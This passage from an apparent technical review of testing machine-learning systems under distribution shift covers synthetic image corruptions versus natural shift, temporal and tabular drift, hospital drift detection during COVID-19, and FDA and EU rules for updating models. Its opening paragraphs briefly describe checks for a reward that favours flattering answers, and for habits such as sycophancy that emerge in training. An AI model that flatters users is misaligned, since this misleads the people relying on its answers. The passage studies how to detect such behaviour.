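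Another check, similar to the two-sentence test for a flipped sign, needs even less compute. The tester takes stored pairs of answers, one candid and one flattering, and scores them with the old and new combinations of rewards. If the order of a pair reverses, the tester can see which kind of answer the new combination favours. This can reveal a bad change of weights before any training, but it can't detect answers that emerge only during optimisation, such as Meta's goodbyes.

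A reward can also affect conversations in which it never applied. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them. A test limited to the Nerdy setting would have missed this spread.

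Nobody would have thought to write an evaluation for the word "goblin" in advance, and OpenAI first checked for it because a safety researcher had come across a few examples. To look for unforeseen habits, a tester can train one model with the new reward and one without it, give both the same prompts, and list the words and phrases whose frequency differs most. This should find a verbal habit easily. It is less likely to find sycophancy, because agreement with a false claim can use the same words as agreement with a true one.

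## Whether artificial image corruption predicts natural shift

CCC, the long stream on which ETA collapsed, consists of artificially corrupted photographs. Such corruptions are easy to produce and adjust, and they leave the correct label unchanged, so the tester doesn't need to collect or label new pictures. But they predict performance in use only if models that perform well on them also perform well under natural changes, such as a new camera or an unfamiliar background.

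### 204 models and seven natural shifts

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large test of whether robustness to artificial image corruption predicts robustness to natural shift. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard networks, 86 that used some method to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

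Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if it uses only unmodified images. ImageNetV2 is a new test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes. Two more sets consist of single frames from videos. They reused these videos for two stricter tests, in which a model had to correctly classify every similar frame near the chosen one. The seventh test uses ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

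The synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions, a version of ImageNet with altered artistic styles, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to pixels calculated to cause errors.

### Accuracy beyond the trend

More accurate models tend to do better on every test. Among the standard networks, ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). A model that does well on shifted images may therefore just be a better model in general. To remove this influence, Taori and colleagues defined

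effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β(x) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model with an ordinary accuracy of x. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to the standard models, after converting both accuracies to log odds.

For example, suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models with those ordinary accuracies typically reach 70% and 82% under the shift, A has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = 5 points and B has 76 − 82 = −6. B is still right slightly more often on the shifted images, so a developer choosing between the two needs both effective robustness and accuracy on shifted images.

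On the stricter test with ImageNet videos, models trained on attacked images (adversarial training) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, meaning they were that much more accurate on the shifted frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted. But adversarial training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the original network.

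Most attempts to make models robust gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on more data, but it helped inconsistently. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on the same images did slightly worse than the trend.

### Eight correlations

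Taori and colleagues then compared the non-standard models' effective robustness on synthetic and natural shifts. The table shows the correlations for the four natural datasets collected differently from ImageNet.

| Natural shift | Average of corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Frames from ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
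| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The eight correlations range from −0.26, for adversarial attacks, to 0.61. For corruptions alone, they range from −0.01 to 0.61. Taori and colleagues conclude that current synthetic measures are at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. This is fair for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but understates the relationship a little for the video frames, where a correlation of 0.61 accounts for 37% of the variance.

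The figure for ImageNetV2 may also be low because almost all the models had an effective robustness between −1.4 and 2.1 points there, which left little natural robustness to predict. Some of that small spread must be sampling error. Individual models are clearer evidence. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images, raised its average accuracy on corruptions from 41.6% to 58.3%. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, so it did about as well there as expected from its ordinary accuracy.

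Averaging also hides large differences between corruptions. Robustness to JPEG compression had a correlation of 0.80 with robustness on the stricter test with ImageNet videos, but only 0.09 with robustness on ImageNetV2. For robustness to brightness changes, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.56. Results also depended on how the corruption was applied. The correlation between robustness to brightness changes and robustness on ObjectNet was 0.48 when the researchers used the published ImageNet-C files and 0.11 when they applied the corruption in memory, possibly in part because the saved files were JPEG-compressed.

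### From many models to one system

A correlation across models shows how well their ranking on one test matches their ranking on another, but it doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular system will lose. Suppose three models lose 5, 10 and 15 percentage points of accuracy in artificial fog, and 20, 22 and 24 in real fog. The correlation is perfect, but a tester who used the artificial loss as a forecast would underestimate the real loss by 9 to 15 points.

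A correlation also doesn't show that improving a model on one test will improve it on the other. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. When they changed the saturation, it lost only 1% of its accuracy, while the baseline lost 12%. But on the video test it lost 18%, almost as much as the baseline's 19%.

The result also depends on which models are in the sample. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions such as paintings and sculptures, the correlation with robustness to corruptions was 0.35 across all models, but 0.76 among those that used robustness methods other than adversarial training. A developer whose system resembles the latter group has more reason to trust a corruption test.

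A corruption test can still be useful for a particular system even if its results correlate only weakly with performance under natural shift. If a camera's lens is likely to go out of focus, the developer needs to know how the system handles blur, whether or not performance on blurred images predicts performance on ObjectNet.

### Choosing corruptions by category

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, replied that the choice of corruptions matters. Standard sets contain several corruptions that damage images in similar ways, so average scores give too much weight to certain weaknesses. The researchers started with 40 corruptions and measured how much training on one protects a network against another.

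Suppose a network trained on neither blur nor noise keeps 40% of its accuracy under blur, one trained on blur keeps 80%, and one trained on noise keeps 60%. Training on noise then adds 20 points, half the 40 points that training on blur adds. If training on blur gives 30% of the protection against noise that training on noise gives, the overlap between the two corruptions is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.4.

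Each corruption has a list of 40 overlap scores. Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar lists into six categories: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour distortions and a mixed group. As a check, they compared the accuracy losses of 21 models. The average correlation between two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

They then drew thousands of random selections of corruptions and compared each with five natural test sets. Selections better predicted losses on the natural sets when they covered more categories, contained equal numbers from each, and were larger. The best design took three corruptions from each of the six categories. The figures below for this design are averages over 1,000 selections.

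| Natural test set | Correlation with balanced selections | Correlation with ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.729 | 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.707 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.725 | 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.796 | 0.807 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.785 | 0.857 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.702 |

The number of corruptions alone doesn't explain the higher mean. Balanced selections of 12 corruptions averaged 0.740, still above ImageNet-C, which has 15. But with 21 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so an advantage of 0.05 might disappear with a different set of models.

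These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues mainly because Laugros and colleagues used a different measure, the raw loss of accuracy. This measure compares models fairly only when their ordinary accuracy is similar. Laugros and colleagues report having checked this, but their models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a large network trained on Instagram photographs. Models of these two kinds score 69.8% and 84.2% on ImageNet in the tables of Taori and colleagues, so some of the correlation probably reflects the models' general quality.

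A selection fitted to known natural shifts may not work for an unknown one. Here the risk of overfitting is moderate, because Laugros and colleagues used the natural sets only to establish the three rules about coverage, balance and size, not to form the categories. But they used the same five sets to show that the rules work, and held none out.

Leaving out each of the five sets in their table in turn gives a rough check. The average of the other four always favours the balanced design over ImageNet-C. Choosing the balanced design would have been right for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, slightly wrong for ObjectNet and clearly wrong for ImageNetV2. Broad coverage is therefore a reasonable default when the coming change is unknown, but it can still be the wrong choice. Picking individual corruptions for their past correlations would be riskier, as the opposite results for JPEG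 compression and brightness show.

### Retests on newer models

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. The researchers compared the scores of models trained on street scenes in ordinary weather on 15 artificial corruptions with the same models' scores on real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation was 0.759, and they concluded that testers don't need to photograph such conditions.

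The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the comparison uses raw scores. A better network scores higher on both tests, which produces a correlation even if neither test measures robustness. This effect may be large. An earlier study of YouTube videos had found correlations near 0.95 between video robustness and accuracy on colour corruptions. When Taori and colleagues adjusted for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.5.

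A corruption's name is poor evidence of what it predicts. Performance on artificial snow had a correlation of 0.867 with performance in real snow, but the correlation for artificial and real fog was only 0.349. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. The brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.270 with real night scenes, which is unsurprising because it makes pictures lighter.

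Another problem is that current models may have been trained on images with similar corruptions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found the kinds of noise, blur and compression used in ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data may score well because it has learned those corruptions rather than because it can handle unfamiliar changes. This may also explain the advantage of larger datasets in the 2020 study.

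Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny pictures of other things. They tested 58 vision models and found much lower and more varied accuracy than on ImageNet-C. They take this as one sign that the distortions are new to the models, although they also chose the distortions to be hard. A separate comparison of image features supports their view, since LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION and ImageNet-C was about 40. In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. LAION-C is useful for measuring how models handle unfamiliar images, but its distortions are so strange that it is a doubtful stand-in for any particular natural change.

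For models that process both images and text, there is more evidence on corruptions than on natural shifts. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. If this also holds for natural shifts, ordinary accuracy is a poorer baseline for these models than for ImageNet networks, and effective robustness is harder to calculate. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers can change with the strength of a corruption, which a single average score hides.

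None of these newer studies repeats the 2020 comparison of effective robustness, so its correlations remain the best evidence for ImageNet models but are unconfirmed for current models. Its warning about ordinary accuracy is still valid and applies directly to the segmentation result. The finding that corruptions differ greatly in what they predict also holds for newer models. The apparent benefit of more training data is harder to interpret than it was in 2020.

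### Later data

Data shift naturally over time in ways that no image filter imitates. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on earlier data and tested them on later data in six tasks. The table shows how models with ordinary training performed, first on unseen examples from the training years and then on later examples.

| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
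| Gender from American school yearbook photographs | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Category of a news story from its headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

AUC is the percentage chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The average loss in the table is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, less than the 20% in the paper's abstract. Neither figure measures how much models usually deteriorate, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially.

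The tasks also involve different kinds of change. Hairstyles and clothes in yearbooks changed over the decades, which is mostly covariate shift. In the research papers, "neural network attack" was at first a computer security phrase but became more common in machine learning, so the likely answer for the same words changed. This is concept drift, which image corruptions can't reproduce.

All the image studies above tested fixed models, so they provide only indirect evidence about adaptive systems. Wild-Time is more relevant because four of its 13 methods learn from the data in chronological order. One of them, simple fine-tuning, raised accuracy on later research papers from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. In the main evaluation, however, the models stopped learning before the test period began. A second evaluation updated the models at each point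 in time and tested them on the next few periods, with broadly similar results. Neither evaluation compares methods on both natural and artificial streams, so it is unknown whether the ranking of adaptation methods on CCC would hold for natural change.

### Changed answers in tables

Tables of records, such as loan applications, have no obvious equivalent of blur. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) observed that researchers had paid little attention to shift in such data, despite its wide use in credit scoring and medicine. OEBench's comparison of generated and recorded streams gives some reason to be cautious about artificial changes in tables too.

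WhyShift, a collection of tests on tabular data from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), separates covariate shift from concept drift. For example, suppose a lender's model is wrong about 10% of employees and 30% of self-employed applicants. In the region where the lender trained it, 80% of applicants are employees, so the overall error is 14%. In a new region, half are employees, so the error would be 20% if the model were as accurate for each group as before. If the actual error is 26%, the different mix of applicants accounts for 6 of the 12 extra points, and changes within the groups account for the other 6.

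Those 6 points are concept drift only if applicants within each group are otherwise similar in the two regions. If self-employed people in the new region are also younger, for instance, part of the difference may be covariate shift within the two broad groups. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer records in each. The tester can reproduce the first 6 points by resampling old records until half come from employees. The tester has to change the answers to reproduce any concept drift in the remainder, and needs labelled records from the new region to know which ones to change.

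## Hospital models, simulated shifts and the arrival of COVID-19

The mix of people a hospital serves changes, as it does for a lender, and a tester can imitate that change by resampling old records. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) did this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, using chest X-rays from Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. Their records run from 2016 to 2020 and include the first wave of COVID-19, so they could compare simulated shifts with a real one.

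### Simulating a different mix of patients

The study used 239,235 X-rays and a fixed classifier that gives a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. A language program extracted the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

For each simulated shift, Kore and colleagues drew a source sample of 4,000 images with the usual mix of patients and a target sample of the same size. They filled 5% to 50% of the target sample with images from a single group, such as men, and drew the rest in the usual way. They repeated each step ten times.

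They describe a 5% fill as a 5% increase, but the group's share grows by less because the rest of the sample already contains some of its members. If the group's usual share is p, a fill of s raises it by s × (1 − p). Patients aged 18 to 35 normally make up 6% of the total, so a 5% fill raises their share by 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 make up 62%, so a 30% fill raises their share by 11.4 points.

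Three detectors compared the samples using maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two-sample tests from the Trendyol study. The first compared the images after a network reduced each to 512 numbers. The second compared the classifier's 14 output probabilities, and the third combined both. None of the detectors needs correct answers. The researchers also tracked the classifier's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings. AUC is the ranking score used for hospital deaths in Wild-Time.

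The average AUC barely changed under most of the shifts, while the detectors responded more strongly as the shifts grew. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the one using only the classifier's outputs was nearly as good. Sensitivity varied widely between patient groups. The combined detector responded to a 5% fill of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% fill of patients over 65.

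Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference. The formula above accounts for part of it, because the same fill changes the younger group's share about 2.5 times as much. But 11.4 points is still more than twice 4.7, so young adults' X-rays probably also differ more from everyone else's.

Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined detector's p-value fell below 0.05 only once the fill of men reached 40%. If half the patients are normally men, a 40% fill raises their share to 70%. With 500 images, the p-value did not fall below 0.1 at any fill. A small provider might need months to take 4,000 X-rays, and a warning could then come too late.

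### Why the average score stayed flat

A flat AUC can be a good sign, because a change in the patients doesn't necessarily harm the classifier. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a later paper on monitoring chest X-rays, treats whether a change is detectable, whether it is relevant to the task and whether it is harmful as separate questions. It also examines what action is justified when the monitors disagree.

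An average can also hide harm. When Kore and colleagues changed the balance between two hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings moved more. Tracking each of the 14 findings separately would reveal such changes, although the curves are noisy.

The way a hospital samples its patients can hide a decline as well. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks an alert system every month on 90 men and 10 women, in proportion to its patients. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, an error rate of 9%. Suppose women then become 90% of the patients. The true error rate rises to about 19%, but a check that still samples 90 men and 10 women continues to show 9%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which do not match its own counts.)

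### The first wave

The researchers studied the real shift by comparing 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the two. They moved this pair of windows through the record, and when lockdown left too few patients, they lengthened the window until it contained 500 images. The combined detector responded, after a delay, to both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave. The average AUC remained stable throughout.

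The simulations had already shown that contrast between the detector and the AUC. They were a poor guide to the sample size required, since 500 images were too few to detect any simulated increase in men but enough to detect the pandemic. They also had no time course, so they couldn't be used to predict the delay.

Shifts simulated by resampling could not have produced the pandemic's main features, because resampling only changes the mix of earlier patients. COVID-19 brought hazy patches in both lungs, a pattern that had been uncommon before, while many people with other illnesses stayed away from hospital.

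The stable AUC is weak evidence that the classifier handled the new disease well. COVID-19 was not among its 14 findings, so if the classifier reported an opacity in an infected lung, the scoring counted that as correct. Kore and colleagues also warn that drift can corrupt automatically extracted labels, which would make the AUC unreliable. The detector's success also calls for some caution, because the pandemic was a single event and the researchers did not correct for repeated testing. At a threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in 20 would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed.

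### Retraining through the pandemic

Kore and colleagues never updated their classifier. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen model with two retrained ones at a hospital in Western Australia. The models used information recorded on arrival to predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted. The "simulation" in the title refers to deployment, which the researchers simulated by replaying 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023 in order, without injecting drift.

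| Model | Average AUC | Error in predicted beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after 2017 | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 | 4.02 |
| Retrained every quarter | 0.892 | 4.48 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the last two bed errors.)

On the data from 2016 and 2017, the frozen model had an AUC of 0.860 and a bed error of only 0.04. After 2017, its AUC improved while its bed forecasts became much worse. This can happen because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. The hospital saw about 208 emergency patients a day, so adding 3.6 percentage points to everyone's probability of admission would add 7.5 beds to the forecast without changing the ranking. Monitoring only AUC would have missed the error that mattered to the hospital's bed managers.

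All the measures worsened most in early 2022, during the state's first major COVID-19 wave. Retraining helped, but the retrained models' bed error also grew over the years. Each retraining used every record since 2016, so the newest patients had little influence. The researchers found no significant difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) came closer to combining simulated and recorded change. They studied a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. They used artificial shifts to choose a drift detector, creating the shifts by adding noise or swapping input columns. They then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 and updated the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, so they tested the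 updates only on recorded changes.

Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or leaving it frozen. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the reported gain over the frozen model, 0.44 in AUC, is implausibly large. The model's AUC for the groups of diseases described in the paper ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the frozen one would have scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also seem to have tuned the updates on the same 18 months, which would inflate the gain.

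The same records contain kinds of change that the artificial shifts did not imitate. In February 2015, two hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks, but the detector found no shift. At another hospital, it responded to a change in how often doctors ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure. That change lowered the model's AUC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A simulation based on the hospital's own routines could imitate such a change by removing BNP results from a growing share of records.

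### How acceptable updates add up

Every update also carries its own risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms and reviewed each later change separately. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under rules agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several possible rules.

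Their main concern was bio-creep, a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a much worse drug. Feng and colleagues considered two measures for software updates, sensitivity (the share of ill patients a model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose.

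Suppose both measures start at 80%. Each update lowers one by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the two take turns.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Update 8 | 75% | 75% |

Each version is acceptable compared with the one before it, but the second update is already worse than the original on both measures. A manufacturer could cause this unintentionally by trying to make the software cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly overfitting to its training data.

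Feng and colleagues simulated changes of this size over 200 rounds, using statistical tests to decide whether to approve each candidate. When they compared candidates only with the latest approved version, sensitivity and specificity ended at about 0.72, while the original model would have stayed at 0.79.

Comparing every candidate with the original model doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Many had become so much better than the original that they could deteriorate for several rounds and still pass. Both measures ended at 0.75 under this rule, compared with 0.80 when candidates were compared with the latest approved version.

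A stricter rule compares each candidate with every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Sensitivity and specificity ended at about 0.78 in the first simulation and 0.80 in the second. However, good updates take longer to reach patients. When every proposal was a real improvement of 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under the stricter rule and 0.790 when every update was approved.

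These simulations kept the patient population constant. In another, conditions changed so that an inferior update looked better than the approved model at certain times. The strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the frozen model. Their averages over the run were closer, at 0.69 and 0.71. The rule prevented bio-creep in a stable population but failed under the kind of change that gives people a reason to update a model. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using the rule.

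Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method for approving updates when the patient population changes. It runs several approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have worked well. It can also withhold a prediction for a fixed penalty. If that penalty is 0.10 and the permitted margin is 0.02, the method keeps the average loss at or below 0.12, as long as the population changes by no more than a set amount at each step. A system that never made a prediction would also meet this limit, so the guarantee protects patients from bad predictions but does not ensure that the system is useful. The method also needs correct answers for a representative sample of patients in every round.

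### Separating a better model from an easier test

Regulators also have difficulty when a manufacturer changes the model and its test data together, because a higher score may just reflect easier patients. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements for this problem. They work at the FDA, but their paper is research and does not set requirements.

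Learning is the updated model's score minus the previous model's score, both on the new data. Potential is the drop in the previous model's score from the old data to the new. The change in the reported score equals learning minus potential. If the previous model has an AUC of 0.80 on the old data and 0.70 on the new, and the updated model reaches 0.78 on the new data, the reported score has fallen by 0.02, but the update recovered 0.08 of the 0.10 lost. The previous model serves as the frozen baseline here. Retention, the third measurement, is the average of the updated model's scores on earlier datasets, weighted toward recent ones.

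Burgon and colleagues tested these measurements on chest X-ray models updated four times. They simulated population shifts by gradually replacing images from one source or type of X-ray machine with images from another. Learning closely followed potential and the score stayed fairly stable when the whole network could change. When only the last layer could change, learning never reached potential and the score gradually fell, although retention remained stable. They could therefore attribute the decline to the model's limited ability to learn rather than to forgetting.

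The experiment used equal numbers of patients with and without the disease, so it doesn't cover changes in how common the disease is. The learning measure also compares each model only with its predecessor, as the rule that allowed bio-creep did. A regulator could detect a slow decline by also running the original model on the new data.

### Change control plans in the United States

FDA now lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without submitting a new application for each, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. The current recommendations are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. FDA had announced the first final version in December 2024. According to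 Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain three parts:

- **Planned modifications.** The manufacturer describes what it intends to change, such as retraining an X-ray model on images from a new machine.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will develop, test and introduce each change.
- **Impact assessment.** It assesses the effects of the changes, which could include the risk that better results on the new machine come with worse results on the old one.

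The protocol needs a credible test, and a simulated shift could supply evidence for that test, although none of these parts requires the manufacturer to inject drift. The manufacturer could gradually add images from the new machine to old data, run its planned retraining, and compare the result with the frozen model on both machines. A long series of simulated updates would show whether the approval rule allows bio-creep.

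The manufacturer must also decide what should trigger an update. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) pointed out that existing rules did not define when an update was necessary or who should detect that a model had become unreliable. It cited a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. Injecting shifts of known size can help set a trigger, but the COVID-19 study shows that a threshold suited to one group of patients may miss changes in another.

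### Feedback loops under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. For those that keep learning in use, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops.

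This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

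Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe tests with injected drift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance and identify shortcomings in the legal provisions. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, asks for reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions in its compliance checklist, *Article 15*. A test with simulated sensor faults or a changed patient mix could be the basis for such a report, but the checklist is the institute's reading of the law.

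Testing for feedback loops requires simulating how doctors respond to a model's alerts and how their response changes the outcomes the model learns from next. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a certain set of symptoms would die without extra care. A model raises an alert for all 100, doctors respond, and only 10 die. If the developer retrains the model on these outcomes without recording the extra care, it learns that the risk is 10% and may stop raising alerts. Deaths among later patients would then return to 30 in 100. Replaying old records can't reveal this loop, because the recorded outcomes stay the same whatever the new model predicts.

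## How severe an injected change should be

A manufacturer that tests its software with simulated shifts has to decide how large to make them. Every system will pass if the shift is too small and fail if it is too large. Neither result helps the manufacturer choose between two systems or decide whether one is ready for release.

### What "20% noise" leaves out

A percentage describes the size of a disturbance only if its unit and reference are stated. For example, if a thermometer reads 20 °C in a room where the temperature normally varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, "20% noise" could mean 4 °C (20% of the reading) or 0.3 °C (20% of the standard deviation).

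| What the 20% refers to | Size of the disturbance |
|---|---|
| The reading in Celsius | 4 °C |
| The same reading in Fahrenheit (68 °F) | 13.6 °F, or 7.6 °C |
| The sensor's range, from −40 to 60 °C | 20 °C |
| The room's normal standard deviation | 0.3 °C |
| The share of readings replaced with random values | None in 80% of readings, possibly a huge error in the rest |

Among the first four, the largest disturbance is 67 times the smallest. "20% label noise" is ambiguous too. It can mean that 20% of labels are wrong, or that the tester replaced 20% of them with random labels. With two classes, half of those replacements match the original label, so only 10% end up wrong.

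Once the unit is clear, the tester can choose the number in at least five ways.

| Method | Strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Match changes in past records | The sizes are realistic | Rare events may be missing from the records |
| Cost a reference model the same accuracy each time | Different kinds of change become comparable | They may not be equally hard for another system |
| Require that an oracle can still do the task | No system fails an impossible test | It excludes faults for which the right response is to stop |
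| Start near the smallest change a monitor can detect | It shows what happens at the edge of detection | A change can be harmful without being detectable |
| Search for the smallest change that breaks the system | It measures the margin of safety | The change may be unrealistic |

### Matching past change

Suppose a company uses a classifier to sort customer messages by topic. For each of the past 24 months, staff have recorded the percentage of correct labels that changed since the month before. From smallest to largest, the figures are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1, 3.9, 5.0 and 9.0.

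The median monthly change is 1.1%. A system that can't cope with a change of this size will struggle in about half of all months. The 95th percentile should represent a bad month, but 24 values are too few to estimate it precisely. Three common formulas give 4.8%, 5.0% and 8.0%, because they treat the gap between the two largest values differently.

The maximum of 9% is not a safe upper limit. If the largest change in a three-year period is equally likely to fall in any month, there is a one in three chance that it falls in the coming year rather than the two years on record. The tester should therefore inject changes larger than 9%, perhaps up to 18%, although the record gives no reason to double the maximum rather than triple it.

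The main weakness of a short record is that it can miss rare events. An event that occurs in one month per decade on average has an 82% chance of being absent from 24 months of data. An event that occurs 1.4 times a year on average still has a 5% chance of being absent. The hospital group near Toronto would have found nothing like COVID-19 in its own records from 2016 to 2019.

Monthly figures also understate change that builds up slowly. If a different 1% of labels changes every month, 12% have changed after a year, which is more than in the worst single month. The tester can also measure change over a full year, but two years of records provide only two yearly measurements that don't overlap.

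### Equal difficulty for a reference model

The company's record doesn't show how much blur in a photograph would be as severe as a 5% change in labels. To compare different kinds of change, a tester can adjust each one until it lowers a frozen reference model's accuracy by the same amount, as Press and colleagues did with ResNet-50 for CCC. A drop from 90% to 70% is then equally severe for that model whether the cause is blur, noise or a new rule.

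The drop in a frozen model's accuracy doesn't show how hard a change is to learn. For example, a two-class classifier might be 90% accurate on every group of cases. If the tester reverses all the labels in a group that makes up a quarter of the data, the frozen model's accuracy falls to 70% (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%). Reversing a random quarter of all labels has the same effect. An adaptive system can learn the new rule for the group and return to 90%, but it can't learn which labels will be reversed at random, so adapting to that change won't improve its accuracy.

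### What an oracle can still do

An oracle baseline distinguishes these two cases. An oracle as good at the task as the original model was would reach 90% after the group reversal but only 70% after the random one. Before the test, the developer could require the oracle to recover at least three quarters of the frozen model's loss. Only the group reversal would meet this requirement.

The rule depends on having a good oracle. If the developer trains it badly or on too little data, a task that is possible will look impossible. A high oracle score shows that good performance is possible, but it doesn't show that the adaptive system had enough time to reach it. The oracle may have trained for weeks, while the system has to recover within an hour.

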